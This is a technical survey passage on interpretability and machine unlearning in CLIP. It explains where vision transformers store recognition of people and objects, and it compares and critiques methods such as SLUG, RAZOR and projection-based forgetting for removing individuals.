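ROME treats one matrix of an MLP layer as a memory. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied a similar reading to vision transformers. If the columns of the first matrix are $k_1,k_2,\dots$ and the rows of the second are $v_1,v_2,\dots$, the layer's output for a token $x$ is

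$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_j \mathrm{GELU}(x\cdot k_j)\,v_j.$$

GELU lets large positive numbers through and brings most negative ones close to zero. When the token matches the pattern $k_j$, the layer adds the vector $v_j$ to the residual stream. Each hidden unit here has its own key and value, whereas ROME uses "key" for the whole list of match scores for one input.

Vilas and colleagues studied classifiers, which end in a matrix with one row for each class. They compared the value vectors with those rows to see which class each vector matches most closely. For CLIP, the text vectors of names could replace the rows, once the value vectors had passed through the final projection.

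The MLP values that matched classes most closely were in the late layers, and MLP layers pushed tokens towards the correct class most often around the second-to-last block. The most active keys there led to values for the correct class more often when the model classified the image correctly. Attention layers made weaker changes, but earlier and in more tokens.

The memory also depends on attention for its input. Vilas and colleagues treated the patch tokens in the last block of one model like the CLS token and found that 60.73% gave the correct class. The figure fell to 0.12% when they blocked attention between patches.

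This may explain why the MLP layers in CLIP make strong updates but have a small direct effect. They could write an identity into the patches shortly before the end of the network, and the last attention layers could then collect it into the CLS token. Vilas and colleagues describe this route in their classifiers, but it is unclear whether CLIP uses it for faces, since those classifiers were trained differently.

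An encoder's training can greatly affect which layers appear to matter most. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored individual MLP neurons by raising their activations from zero to their normal value and adding up the effect on the prediction. They compared two 12-layer transformers with the same patch size and training images. One had learned from labels, and the other had first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The layers where influential neurons were concentrated were almost reversed between the two. Wang and colleagues take this partly as a sign that scoring neurons one at a time is inadequate, and they propose scoring a path with one neuron from each layer instead. Whether the reversal comes from the training or the scoring method, it would be risky to assume that an edit location found in one encoder holds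 for another.

### Tracing CLIP's image encoder

Causal tracing includes indirect effects, because everything after the restored activation runs as normal. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied it to CLIP's image encoder. Their output measure was the similarity between a picture and a description such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They added random noise to the picture, restored the clean activation of one token at one layer, and computed the share of the lost similarity that came back:

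$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\text{restored}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

Here $s$ is the similarity, measured for the original picture, the noisy picture, and the noisy picture with the activation restored. A value of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means none. The value can exceed 1 if restoring the activation raises the similarity above that of the original picture, or fall below 0 if it lowers the similarity below that of the noisy picture.

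The researchers tested whether the influential tokens sit on the object in the description. Each patch token corresponds to a square of the picture, and each object had a hand-drawn box around it. They measured overlap as the area shared by the patch and the box, divided by the total area the two cover. Over 100 samples, the correlation between $\Gamma$ and overlap was 0.062, so overlap accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in $\Gamma$. The correlation was low at every layer, rising slightly towards the end. In six larger models that answer questions about pictures, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

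In one example, restoring a single token recovered 72% of the lost similarity, although its overlap with the box was only 0.049. The token may still have been squarely on the object, because a patch that lies completely inside a box can score no higher than its own area divided by the box's area. For a box as large as 20 patches, the maximum is 0.05. Patches on large objects therefore score lower than patches on small ones, which would weaken a correlation across different pictures even if every influential patch lay on its object. However, box size doesn't explain why several other highly ranked tokens had no overlap with the box at all.

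After a few layers of attention, a token outside the box may still carry information about the object inside it. Vilas and colleagues found that, in deep layers, patches beside an object often encoded its class. When they deleted every patch showing the object, the share of remaining patches that did so fell from 56.24% to 38.68%, so the surroundings alone were often enough to indicate the class. Joseph and Nanda list it as an open problem why patches in CLIP's upper layers hold information about the whole image.

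The low correlation shows that the position of the face in the picture is a poor guide to which tokens matter, though CLIP may still use the face when it recognises someone. This may be less of a problem for editing an MLP layer than it seems, because the layer applies the same weights to every token, so the edit acts wherever a matching pattern appears, even outside the face.

Kumar S and colleagues used descriptions of people and things, so their results are only indirect evidence about how an encoder recognises a named individual. They also restored whole token states, so their results don't show whether attention heads or MLP layers were responsible.

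### What to corrupt and where to restore

Tracing in a sentence has a clear target, the words that name the subject. The target is even clearer in the captions that Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) used to study CLIP's text encoder in *How and where does CLIP process negation?* They compared captions of the same length that differ in one word, such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". They ran the positive caption through the encoder and inserted activations from the negative one, one layer and position at a time.

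When the negative caption was the wrong one and CLIP chose correctly, inserting the activation at the word "no" reproduced 90% of the effect after the first layer, 69% after the third and only 18% after the fourth. By then the effect had begun to shift to the last two tokens, and in the final layers the end-of-text token accounted for most of it.

A photograph of Keller has no single token for Keller. Her face may cover dozens of patches, and her hair, her clothes and the background may also help identify her. Adding noise to the whole picture hides everything, not only her identity, so an activation can restore her score just by making the picture look like a photograph of a woman again. Adding noise only to her face requires someone to decide where the face ends, and it leaves the other clues in place. The nearest equivalent of swapping one word would be to replace her face with a stranger's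 while keeping the pose, lighting and background the same, which is much harder than replacing "some" with "no" in a sentence.

Some of this comes down to the score. Here are invented similarities for a photograph of Keller.

| Run | Anna Keller | Maria Costa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Corrupted | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| One activation restored | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

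Restoring the activation recovers 0.06 of the 0.10 lost from the score for Keller's name alone, so $\Gamma$ is 0.6. But the difference between the scores for the two names does not recover at all, so the activation brought back something that both names share. Quantmeyer and colleagues used the difference between two captions as their score, and a trace for a particular person would need a similar score.

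The results also depend on the kind of corruption. Kumar S and colleagues tried blur and a form of noise taken from image-generating models on the six larger models. The correlation with overlap was low under both, but the strength of the most influential tokens changed. The average peak in Qwen-2.5 was 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur, while in LLaVA-1.5 it was 0.95 and 0.64. The noise results varied widely between runs. Anyone using one of these maps to choose where to edit would therefore be relying partly on the choice of corruption.

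Choosing which position to restore is just as hard. In GPT, the last token of the subject's name was the natural choice. In a vision transformer, every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer, so no position has that role. The CLS token is the obvious candidate, but its final state completely determines the embedding, so restoring that state recovers the entire score without showing where the model recognises the entity. Joseph and Nanda add that there is no dictionary of what patches mean. A yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch" or "bird", so a researcher who finds an influential patch may still not know what it represents.

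### Heads that respond to written words

Researchers have had more success separating two broad kinds of recognition, reading words and recognising objects. CLIP does both, and words in a picture can override the objects. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for this effect in five CLIP vision transformers.

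For each head in the last fifth of the layers, Liu and colleagues trained a network to rewrite the head's output as a few active features from a large dictionary. They then scored each feature for clarity and text attribution. Clarity is the average similarity, in CLIP's own embedding space, of the images that activate the feature. It is high for a feature that activates on Siamese cats, which resemble one another, and low for one that activates on printed letters, which appear on shop signs, book covers and watermarks that have little else in common. To measure text attribution, they added a strip of text to each image and calculated how much of the feature's activation came from the patches under the text. When they averaged the scores over each head's features, heads with low clarity mostly had high text attribution. They call heads with low clarity or high text attribution lexical, and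 those at the opposite end semantic.

The lexical heads were tested by making the CLS token attend only to itself in those heads, so that it collected nothing from the picture through them. The weights stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of objects that CLIP named correctly, averaged over the five models. The last three columns are for sets of pictures with misleading words in them.

| Heads suppressed | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
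|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Chosen by clarity, only when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

This is stronger evidence than a map of what heads respond to, because suppressing the heads changed the outcome in the predicted direction and, on average, left ordinary recognition nearly intact. In the largest model, however, suppressing the heads with low clarity lowered the score on ordinary images by about three points. The version that acts only on unusually active heads reduced that drop to 0.4. Two of the test sets are small, with 171 and 110 images.

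The label "lexical" may mislead, because the text attribution score picks out heads that respond to lettering whether or not it spells anything. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, the score ranked the heads in their smallest model in almost the same order (correlation 0.978). In that model, blank and solid strips also gave nearly as useful a ranking as real text, so some of the heads may respond to borders.

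### Several routes to one person

CLIP can thus arrive at the same name from different evidence. It can recognise Spider-Man from the costume, a drawing, the written word, and perhaps the face of Peter Parker, his civilian identity. It can recognise Keller from her face, her name on a conference badge, or the people she usually appears with. At least the written words are processed partly by separate heads. CLIP still recognised objects when Liu and colleagues blocked those heads, so if someone edited the parts that process faces, CLIP could well still recognise Keller from her badge. Nobody in these studies tested this with a person, so this is an inference from results on objects and printed labels.

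If the forget set contains only portraits, an edit can reduce forget accuracy to zero and still leave CLIP able to identify Keller from a captioned photograph. Blocking the lexical heads as well would prevent this, but it would also weaken CLIP's response to every other word that appears in a picture.

The alternative is to edit where the routes meet. The Spider-Man neuron, near the end of a convolutional CLIP, responds to the costume, drawings of the character and the written word, so a change at that depth could remove several routes at once. But the neuron also responds to Spider-Man's villains, and the Trump neuron also responds to Pence. An edit late enough to remove both Keller's face and her badge may therefore also impair recognition of her colleagues, while an earlier edit that affects only her face may miss the badge.

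## Removing a person from CLIP by changing one or a few layers

The simplest test of locate-and-edit on CLIP is to change a single layer and check whether a person's photographs stop matching their name while other images keep their labels. Cai, Tan and Asif (2024) ran this test in *Single Layer Single Gradient Unlearning*, using a method they later named SLUG (Single Layer Unlearning Gradient). SLUG uses gradients, which measure how much a loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It does not trace activations, so it doesn't require choosing what to corrupt in a photograph or which token to restore.

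Researchers were already using gradients for machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Gradient ascent changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, but too many steps ruin the model's accuracy on everything else. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone does little damage, but the model also forgets very little. A combined method takes a number of ascent steps and then the same number of fine-tuning steps.

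Two later methods change only some of the weights. SalUn (Saliency Unlearning) updates the weights whose gradients on the forget set exceed a threshold. If the threshold is the median, half the weights in the network still change. SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening) shrinks weights that are disproportionately important to the forget set. The weights that both methods pick are scattered through the whole network, whereas SLUG looks for a single layer to change.

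### How SLUG chooses a layer

SLUG starts with two losses. On the retain set it uses CLIP's own contrastive loss. On the forget set it uses

$$L_{\text{forget}}=1-\cos(\mathbf v,\mathbf t),$$

averaged over photographs of the person and their captions. This loss is low when the photographs lie close to their captions, so forgetting means raising it. Unlike the contrastive loss, it acts only on the matching pair. Cai and colleagues report that using the contrastive loss for forgetting doesn't work well.

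They compute the gradient of each loss once, on the original model. Write $g_f$ for the forget gradient and $g_r$ for the retain gradient in layer $l$, whose weights are $\theta_l$. A "layer" here is a single weight matrix, such as the one that combines the outputs of the attention heads. Each layer gets two scores:

$$\mathrm{Importance}(l)=\frac{\lVert g_f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert},\qquad \mathrm{Alignment}(l)=\cos(g_f,g_r).$$

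Importance is high if a small relative change to the layer would have a large effect on the forget loss. Alignment predicts the side effects. If the edit adds $\lambda g_f$ to the weights, the retain loss changes by approximately

$$\lambda\, g_f\cdot g_r.$$

When this number is positive, the step that moves photographs of Keller away from her name also moves other photographs away from their captions. When it is zero, the retain loss stays the same, at least for small steps.

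SLUG looks for a layer with high importance and low alignment, but no layer is likely to be best on both. It therefore keeps the Pareto front, which is every layer that no other layer beats on both scores. Here are four layers with invented scores.

| Layer | Importance | Alignment | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.50 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.10 | yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.30 | no |
| D | 0.2 | 0.02 | yes |

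Layer C is eliminated because layer B is both more important and less aligned. The other three layers each strike a different balance between high importance and low alignment. In real models, this step reduces hundreds of layers to a handful.

### How far to move the weights

The edit moves the chosen layer's weights in the direction that increases the forget loss, which lowers the similarity between the person's photographs and their captions. Cai and colleagues' printed update equation has a minus sign before the gradient, which, taken literally, would raise this similarity. The minus sign is probably a slip or a different convention for the loss, because their stated objective is to raise the forget loss and the similarities fell in their experiments.

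SLUG chooses the step size, $\lambda$, by binary search. It starts with a small step and measures forget accuracy. If the model still recognises the person in any of the photographs, SLUG doubles the step. Suppose steps of 1 and 2 are too small and a step of 4 brings forget accuracy to zero. SLUG then tries 3, then 2.5 or 3.5 depending on the result, and so on. Among the steps with the lowest forget accuracy, it keeps the one that leaves the highest accuracy on other images. It repeats the search for every layer on the Pareto front and picks the layer by the same rule.

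The search is necessary because a step that is too large also damages unrelated concepts. The project page by Cai and colleagues shows this with an edit that removes Elon Musk from the image generator Stable Diffusion. As the step grows, pictures of Mark Zuckerberg, Taylor Swift and a sea turtle also match their prompts less closely.

SLUG protects other knowledge less than the language-model methods do. ROME's matrix $C$ steers a change away from heavily used directions, and AlphaEdit removes the part of a change that would affect its stored keys. In SLUG, the retain set influences which layer changes and by how much, but the direction of the change comes from the forget set alone. The alignment score is a single number for a whole layer, averaged over thousands of images, so it can be zero either because the edit affects none of them or because it helps as many as it harms.

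### What five removals cost

For each person, Cai and colleagues found between about 1,000 and 6,000 matching image-caption pairs in the LAION-400M collection. Their retain set was one slice of the same collection, about 7,900 pairs. They tested recognition on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using 100 people who appear often in LAION-400M. They tested general ability on ImageNet.

The main experiment removed five people from a small CLIP model. Accuracy on those people (forget accuracy) fell from 73.05% to 0, and the right name was not among the top five either. This is a stronger result than in the earlier example, where Keller's name only fell to second place. ImageNet accuracy fell from 60.12% to 59.96%, and accuracy on the CelebA celebrities from 61.38% to 58.32%.

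The search keeps increasing the step until it finds a zero, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. Cai and colleagues also chose the layer and step size using 5% of the test images, so some of the images that guided the edit also counted towards its score. This probably didn't inflate the ImageNet figure much, because choosing with all 50,000 images instead of the 2,500 in the 5% sample raised the final accuracy only to 60.04%. With 500 images, it was 58.83%.

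Part of the drop on CelebA may be intended, because the removed person may be one of the 100 celebrities in the average. Cai and colleagues don't say whether they left that person out. If all 100 people have the same number of photographs, a person recognised 73.05% of the time contributes about 0.73 points to the average. Removing them would explain at most 0.73 of the 3.06 points lost, so at least 2.33 points must come from people the edit was not meant to remove.

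So the damage to other faces was at least 14 times the damage on ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 0.16 points. A test on ImageNet alone would have missed most of it. The average also doesn't show whether the loss was spread across all the celebrities or concentrated in a few look-alikes.

Cai and colleagues also removed seven object classes, including basketball, castle and rifle. Accuracy on all seven fell to zero, and accuracy on the remaining ImageNet classes fell from 60.16% to between 58.13% and 60.13%. The tests used only 10,000 images, or about ten per class, and the starting accuracies are consistent with counts like 6 correct out of 11 for beach and 3 out of 7 for rifle. After "revolver" was removed, accuracy on related classes was 43.59%. Without a figure from before the edit, we cannot tell whether the edit harmed those classes or they were already difficult.

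### Whether the choice of layer mattered

The comparison below of ways to choose which weights to edit comes closest to testing whether location matters. All the edits used one gradient step and the same five people. The figures are percentages.

| Weights changed | Forget accuracy | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.05 | 60.12 | 61.38 |
| SLUG's layer | 0 | 59.96 | 58.32 |
| A random layer | 0 | 33.38 | 52.90 |
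| One layer, by importance alone | 0 | 21.04 | 42.00 |
| One layer, by alignment alone | 0 | 31.08 | 54.16 |
| All layers on the Pareto front | 0 | 59.92 | 51.64 |
| All layers | 0 | 59.70 | 53.74 |
| Scattered weights, as in SalUn | 4.44 | 48.23 | 37.38 |

Removal hardly depended on which layer was edited. Even editing a random layer reduced forget accuracy to zero, though the right name stayed in the top five for 6.91% of photographs. Hase and colleagues found something similar in language models, where ROME could insert a fact at almost any layer. The result does not support the idea that CLIP stores a face in one particular matrix.

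The choice of layer did affect the damage. Editing a random layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost 27 points, compared with 0.16 for the layer SLUG chose. Editing the most important layer did even more damage than editing a random one, on both ImageNet and CelebA. This is probably because a layer with a strong influence on one person has a strong influence on everyone, so choosing by importance alone leads to layers where any change is risky.

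However, changing all the layers at once left ImageNet accuracy at 59.70%, almost as high as SLUG left it. So CLIP's general abilities can survive an edit that doesn't target particular layers. This is probably because the change is spread across many layers, whereas a single badly chosen layer has to absorb all of it. Suppose $n$ layers have gradients of equal size and the forget loss has to rise by a fixed amount. To a first approximation, each layer then needs only $1/n$ of the step that a single layer would need. The squared size of the whole change is also $1/n$ of what it would be for a single layer, because $n$ layers each contribute $1/n^2$.

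Changing only SLUG's layer preserved other faces better than changing all layers, at 58.32% against 53.74%. This 4.6-point gap is the best evidence in the table for locating before editing. It may overstate the value of the two scores, though, because SLUG tries every layer on the Pareto front and keeps the one that performs best. The comparison doesn't include a fair baseline, which would try the same number of random layers and keep the best of those.

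SSD, which changes weights throughout the network, left CelebA accuracy at 35.96% in the main comparison. Cai and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the whole model, with and without fine-tuning afterwards. They found that recomputing the gradient at every step balanced forgetting and accuracy no better than a single well-sized step in one layer.

### Different models, different layers

The layer Cai and colleagues edited depended on the model and the person. To remove Elon Musk, they edited an attention matrix near the end of the image encoder in two smaller models, and the first MLP matrix of the last layer in a larger model with 24 layers. In EVA01-g-14, the largest model they tested, they edited an attention matrix in the text encoder.

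The late position of the layers in the image encoders fits Gandelsman and colleagues' finding that late attention layers contribute most of what determines the label. But it isn't independent evidence for that finding, because gradients are also likely to be large in layers with a short path to the output.

Photographs of the person still match one another after the EVA01 edit, which is a weakness of any edit to the text side. Forget accuracy can't distinguish such an edit from one that changes how the model encodes the face.

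Cai and colleagues also removed up to six people together. They computed a gradient for each person on the original model, assigned each person a separate layer, and applied all the changes at once. In grids of image-caption similarities, the scores for the six people fell while the others stayed mostly the same. They gave no accuracy figures for these joint edits. A method that uses up to one layer per person would run out of good layers quickly, whereas MEMIT can put thousands of facts into the same six layers of a language model.

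### Ten people removed from LLaVA

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so editing the encoder should change which people LLaVA can name. Cai and colleagues removed ten celebrities from LLaVA-1.5, one at a time, and showed the model 100 photographs of each, asking "What is the name of the person in the image?"

Before the edits, LLaVA gave the right name for 99.5% of the photographs. Afterwards the average was 2.8%, with three people at zero and Mark Zuckerberg highest at 7%. This is good evidence that the edit affects more than CLIP's own similarity scores, because LLaVA takes the encoder's output as a sequence of tokens and writes its answer without a list of names to choose from.

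The side effects varied between tests. On GQA, a set of questions about the content of images, the average score fell only from 61.28 to 60.24. On MMBench, a broader test, it fell from 62.97 to 59.95. The loss was much larger on MME, which scores perception and reasoning separately. Its perception score fell 12.5%, from 1481 to an average of 1296. All ten edits lowered it, to between 1178 (after removing Lady Gaga) and 1413 (after removing Tom Cruise). Cai and colleagues describe overall performance as comparable to the original model's, which is reasonable for GQA but generous for MME perception.

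In one example, LLaVA described Taylor Swift as "woman" after the edit, which is what a privacy request would ask for. But Cai and colleagues note on their project page that the edits can also lead to a wrong name or gender. Even if the person who asked for removal might not object to this, a stranger would object to having their name attached to that person's photograph.

Low scores also do not prove that the knowledge is gone, and Cai and colleagues do not claim complete erasure. When they used SLUG to remove churches from Stable Diffusion by editing its text encoder, ordinary prompts still produced a church 4% of the time, and prompts optimised with access to the model's weights did so 80% of the time. They ran no such attack on the edited image encoders, and they left open whether further training would bring a removed person back.

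### RAZOR and the case for several layers

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, argue that single-layer edits are brittle. If several parts of the network help to recognise a person, changing one of them may not be enough. Their method uses the same two gradients as SLUG but combines them into one score per layer or attention head:

$$\phi(l)=\frac{\lVert g_f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert+\varepsilon}\,\bigl(1-\cos(g_f,g_r)\bigr)^{\alpha}.$$

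The first factor is SLUG's importance, with a tiny number $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero. The second lowers the score of layers where forgetting and retaining conflict, and the exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly. With $\alpha=1$, layer B in the earlier example scores $0.6\times0.9=0.54$ and layer A scores $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. With $\alpha=0.5$, A scores higher, 0.64 to 0.57. With $\alpha=0$, only importance counts, and choosing by importance alone gave the worst ImageNet result in SLUG's comparison.

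RAZOR edits every layer whose score exceeds a threshold. It runs a separate search for each step size. If the model misses its targets for forgetting and retention, RAZOR recalculates the scores, adds the best remaining layer, and tries again, up to six times.

The edit combines three losses. The retain and forget losses are the same as SLUG's. The third, the mismatch loss, is the average change in similarity on the forget set since before the edit:

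$$L_{\text{mismatch}}=\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f}\bigl(\cos(\mathbf v_i,\mathbf t_i)-\cos(\mathbf v_i^{0},\mathbf t_i^{0})\bigr).$$

Ranjan and colleagues present it as a way to keep the edit stable. For CLIP, it can't do that. The original similarities, marked with a zero, are constants, so the gradient of this loss is simply $-g_f$. Inserting it into their update gives

$$\Delta\theta_l=\eta\,\bigl[(\lambda_f\rho+\lambda_m)\,g_f-g_r\bigr],$$

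where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_f$, $\rho$ and $\lambda_m$ are weights that the user sets. The mismatch loss only makes the push towards forgetting stronger. The useful difference from SLUG is the term $-g_r$, through which the retain set helps to decide the direction of the edit as well as its place.

### How far RAZOR's results support it

The table shows the main results of Ranjan and colleagues on CLIP at full numerical precision. "Forget" is the percentage of forget-set images that the model still labels correctly, and "retain" is its accuracy on images it should still recognise. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten object categories.

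| Method | CIFAR-10 forget | CIFAR-10 retain | ImageNet forget | ImageNet retain | LAION forget | LAION retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 52.0 | 25.0 | 52.5 | 30.0 | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| SalUn | 97.0 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 |
| SLUG | 67.5 | 87.5 | 68.0 | 88.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 |
| RAZOR | 52.5 | 89.0 | 53.5 | 92.0 | 40.0 | 94.0 |

RAZOR removes more of the target than SLUG on all three datasets and preserves slightly more of the rest of the model. SSD removes about as much but badly damages everything else. On the two object datasets, SalUn preserves the rest of the model but removes almost none of the target.

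These forget scores aren't comparable to the zeros that Cai and colleagues reported, because the model here chooses between only two prompts, one for the forgotten class and one for a retained class. Guessing gives about 50%, so a score of 52.5% means the model has almost no preference left. Zero would not be ideal on this test, because a model that always picks the wrong name still reveals the right one. SLUG's 67.5% is puzzling, since its search normally continues until forget accuracy reaches zero. Ranjan and colleagues may have given the search a different target or fewer steps.

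They also measure privacy leakage, defined as the average squared change in image-caption similarity caused by the edit, and treat zero as perfect. RAZOR scores 0.00. But if the similarities between a person's photographs and captions don't change, the model hasn't forgotten anything. If the measure covers other images instead, the score shows that the edit didn't affect them, which is useful but has little to do with privacy.

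The average similarity on the forget set also fell less than the examples suggest. For the LAION images, it was 27.46 after RAZOR and 28.20 after SLUG, apparently on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. *RAZOR* includes a grid in its supplement in which Taylor Swift's similarity to her own name drops to nearly zero. Given the average, either this drop was not typical or the grid uses a different scale. *RAZOR* also claims in the supplement that the method provably erases the target from the embedding space, but the argument covers only the pairs in the forget set, not new photographs.

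Ranjan and colleagues report that RAZOR's edits survive quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory and can undo unlearning in language models. Their 8-bit results call for caution because all the retain scores for RAZOR and SLUG equal the full-precision scores divided by 1.01. For example, 89.00 becomes 88.12 and 94.00 becomes 93.07. Separate measurements would rarely produce the same ratio every time, and the paper doesn't explain it.

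There is little direct evidence that single-layer edits are brittle. In RAZOR's own ablation on CIFAR-10, leaving out the rounds that add further layers changed forget accuracy from 52.5% to 53.0% and retain accuracy from 89.00% to 88.82%. Adding layers after the first round therefore made almost no difference, but the first round can already include several layers, so this doesn't show that one would have been enough. Editing all layers lowered retain accuracy to 78%, which supports choosing layers but doesn't show how many to choose. The ablation doesn't include a version of RAZOR limited to one layer, which would have tested the claim. In SLUG's comparison, editing the whole Pareto front instead of one layer lowered the CelebA score by 6.7 points and didn't improve forgetting.

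RAZOR cut the rate at which LLaVA-1.6 named ten celebrities from 97.25% to about 2%, while the model's perception score on MME fell from 1454 to about 1319. The supplement to *RAZOR* compares these results with SLUG results that it labels as coming from the same model. However, for all seven people tested in both papers, the SLUG figures match those published for LLaVA-1.5, which started with a higher perception score. For those seven people, the perception score fell 12.0% from its starting value with SLUG and 8.7% with RAZOR. RAZOR still did better, but the difference in base models may explain part of the gap.

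The two methods also edit at different depths. In CLIP, 56% of RAZOR's edits fell in layers 5 to 8 and 32% in layers 9 to 12, while the image-encoder layers that SLUG picked for Elon Musk were near the end. The supplement's map of RAZOR's edits is for CLIP's text encoder, so the percentages may show where a name, rather than a face, is easiest to remove.

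## Removing a concept from CLIP without locating it first

SLUG and RAZOR choose which weights to change before editing them. To judge how much this step helps, we need to know how well other methods remove concepts from CLIP without it. The five methods below rely mainly on a training objective, or on a change at the very end of the network, to remove a concept and preserve the rest. Two of them also rank layers, so those two differ only partly from SLUG and RAZOR.

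### Smoothing the response to noise

*Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples* (Kravets and Namboodiri, 2024) describes an early method for removing a class from CLIP without using photographs. The method starts from random pixels and adjusts them until CLIP assigns the image to the class to be removed. The resulting images don't look like the class to a person, but they were good enough for unlearning.

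The method then adds random noise $\epsilon$ to each synthetic image $x$ and trains both encoders to reduce

$$\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x+\epsilon)\rVert}{\lVert\epsilon\rVert}+\frac{\lVert g(y)-f(x+\epsilon)\rVert}{\lVert\epsilon\rVert}\right],$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder and $y$ a caption with the class name. The first term limits how much the output changes for a given change in the input, a property that mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. It pushes the encoder to treat the image like a noisy copy that has lost some of its detail. Words are discrete, so one can't add a little noise to a caption, and the second term uses the noisy image as a stand-in.

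The reason this makes CLIP forget is not obvious. If both terms reached zero, the image and its caption would have the same embedding and so match perfectly. The forgetting must therefore come from how the weights change before then. The method stops early, once accuracy on the synthetic images drops below a threshold.

In each round, the method updates only the layers with the largest average gradients, and it adds layers and noise if accuracy isn't falling. This resembles choosing layers by importance alone, which did badly in SLUG's comparison, but this method spreads the change over many small steps in both encoders. Kravets and Namboodiri report that updating all the weights made CLIP forget too much, but the table they cite has no row for that test.

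They tested a convolutional CLIP on 12 classes, three from each of four collections (cars, dogs, flowers and general objects). Average accuracy on the target class fell from 66.9% to 4.6%, while accuracy on the other classes in the same collection went from 64.8% to 64.4%. When the test captions were phrased differently, target accuracy fell from 52.2% to 13.3%. When they left out the text term and changed only the image encoder, target accuracy fell only to 60.6%. SLUG removed people by changing the image encoder alone, so this failure is probably due to the smoothing loss rather than to image-side edits in general.

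Kravets and Namboodiri also used the edited model to search for images. When they searched by class name, the share of top results that showed the right class fell from 83% to 8%. When they searched with a picture of the class instead, it fell only from 42% to 33%, and over the top ten results it didn't fall at all. They also found that the original CLIP can match pictures of a class even when it can't identify the class by name, and concluded that breaking the link between image and text is enough to forget a class. That seems reasonable for a breed of dog but much less so for a person, because a search with one photograph of the person would still find the others.

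### Changing only the shared space

Kravets and Namboodiri later stopped using synthetic images. In *Zero-Shot CLIP Class Forgetting via Text-Image Space Adaptation* (2025), they adapt the space that images and captions share, and report complete removal of the target class whichever image encoder CLIP uses. *Erasing CLIP Memories* (Mishra, 2025) describes their method as a projection with trained low-rank weights, which uses class descriptions written by a language model to protect the other classes. Mishra replaces the training with a null-space projection at the final layer, calculated directly from a formula.

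A simplified version with one name shows what a change so close to the output can do. Let $\mathbf t$ be the text vector for "Anna Keller", scaled to length 1, and delete the part of every image vector that points along it:

$$\mathbf v'=\mathbf v-(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf t)\,\mathbf t.$$

Now $\mathbf v'\cdot\mathbf t=0$ for every photograph of anyone, including photographs of Keller that nobody used in the edit. For any other caption $\mathbf u$, the score becomes

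$$\mathbf v'\cdot\mathbf u=\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf u-(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf t)(\mathbf t\cdot\mathbf u).$$

In the earlier example, Keller's photograph scored 0.30 for her own name, 0.26 for Maria Costa and 0.24 for Joan Reid. Suppose the text vectors for the other two names each have a similarity of 0.7 to the vector for hers. Projecting her name out of the image vector lowers her score to 0 and theirs by 0.21 (0.7 × 0.30), to 0.05 and 0.03, so Keller now ranks last. (The projection also shortens the image vector, but that affects all the names equally.) A nickname that used to score 0.28, also with a similarity of 0.7 to her full name, would now score 0.07 and rank first. Every other way of referring to her therefore needs its own projection.

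The side effects depend on how similar people's names are, not how similar their faces are. Suppose a photograph of Anna Kellerman scores 0.30 for her own name, 0.28 for Anna Keller's and 0.24 for Maria Costa's. If the names Kellerman and Keller, with their shared first name, have a similarity of 0.95, removing Keller lowers Kellerman's own score to 0.034 and Costa's to 0.044, so CLIP now identifies her as Maria Costa.

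Photographs of Keller remain close to one another. If two had a similarity of 0.80 and each scored 0.30 for her name, their dot product falls by 0.09, and their similarity is 0.78 after correcting for the shorter vectors. The layers before the final one are unchanged, so LLaVA, which reads the patch tokens before this projection, would still receive all the information it previously used to name her. Anyone with a copy of the original CLIP can also put the old final matrix back.

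Mishra found that removing only part of the component along the target directions can balance what the model forgets against what it keeps. *Selective, Controlled and Domain-Agnostic Unlearning in Pretrained CLIP* (2025) instead enlarges the set of directions to remove by adding visual prototypes, which are synthetic examples of how the class looks to CLIP, to the text directions. This could also weaken the similarity between photographs, but other people's faces may share some of the removed directions.

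### Training on three objectives at once

CLIPErase makes no attempt to keep the change small. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPErase*, train both encoders for 20 passes through the data on a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{retain}}+3L_{\text{forget}}+3L_{\text{consistency}}.$$

The forgetting loss is the average dot product between the embeddings of the forget-set images and their captions, so reducing it makes the paired embeddings less similar. The retention loss is CLIP's own contrastive loss on the retain set. The consistency loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and the edited model's outputs for the retain set, computed separately for images and text.

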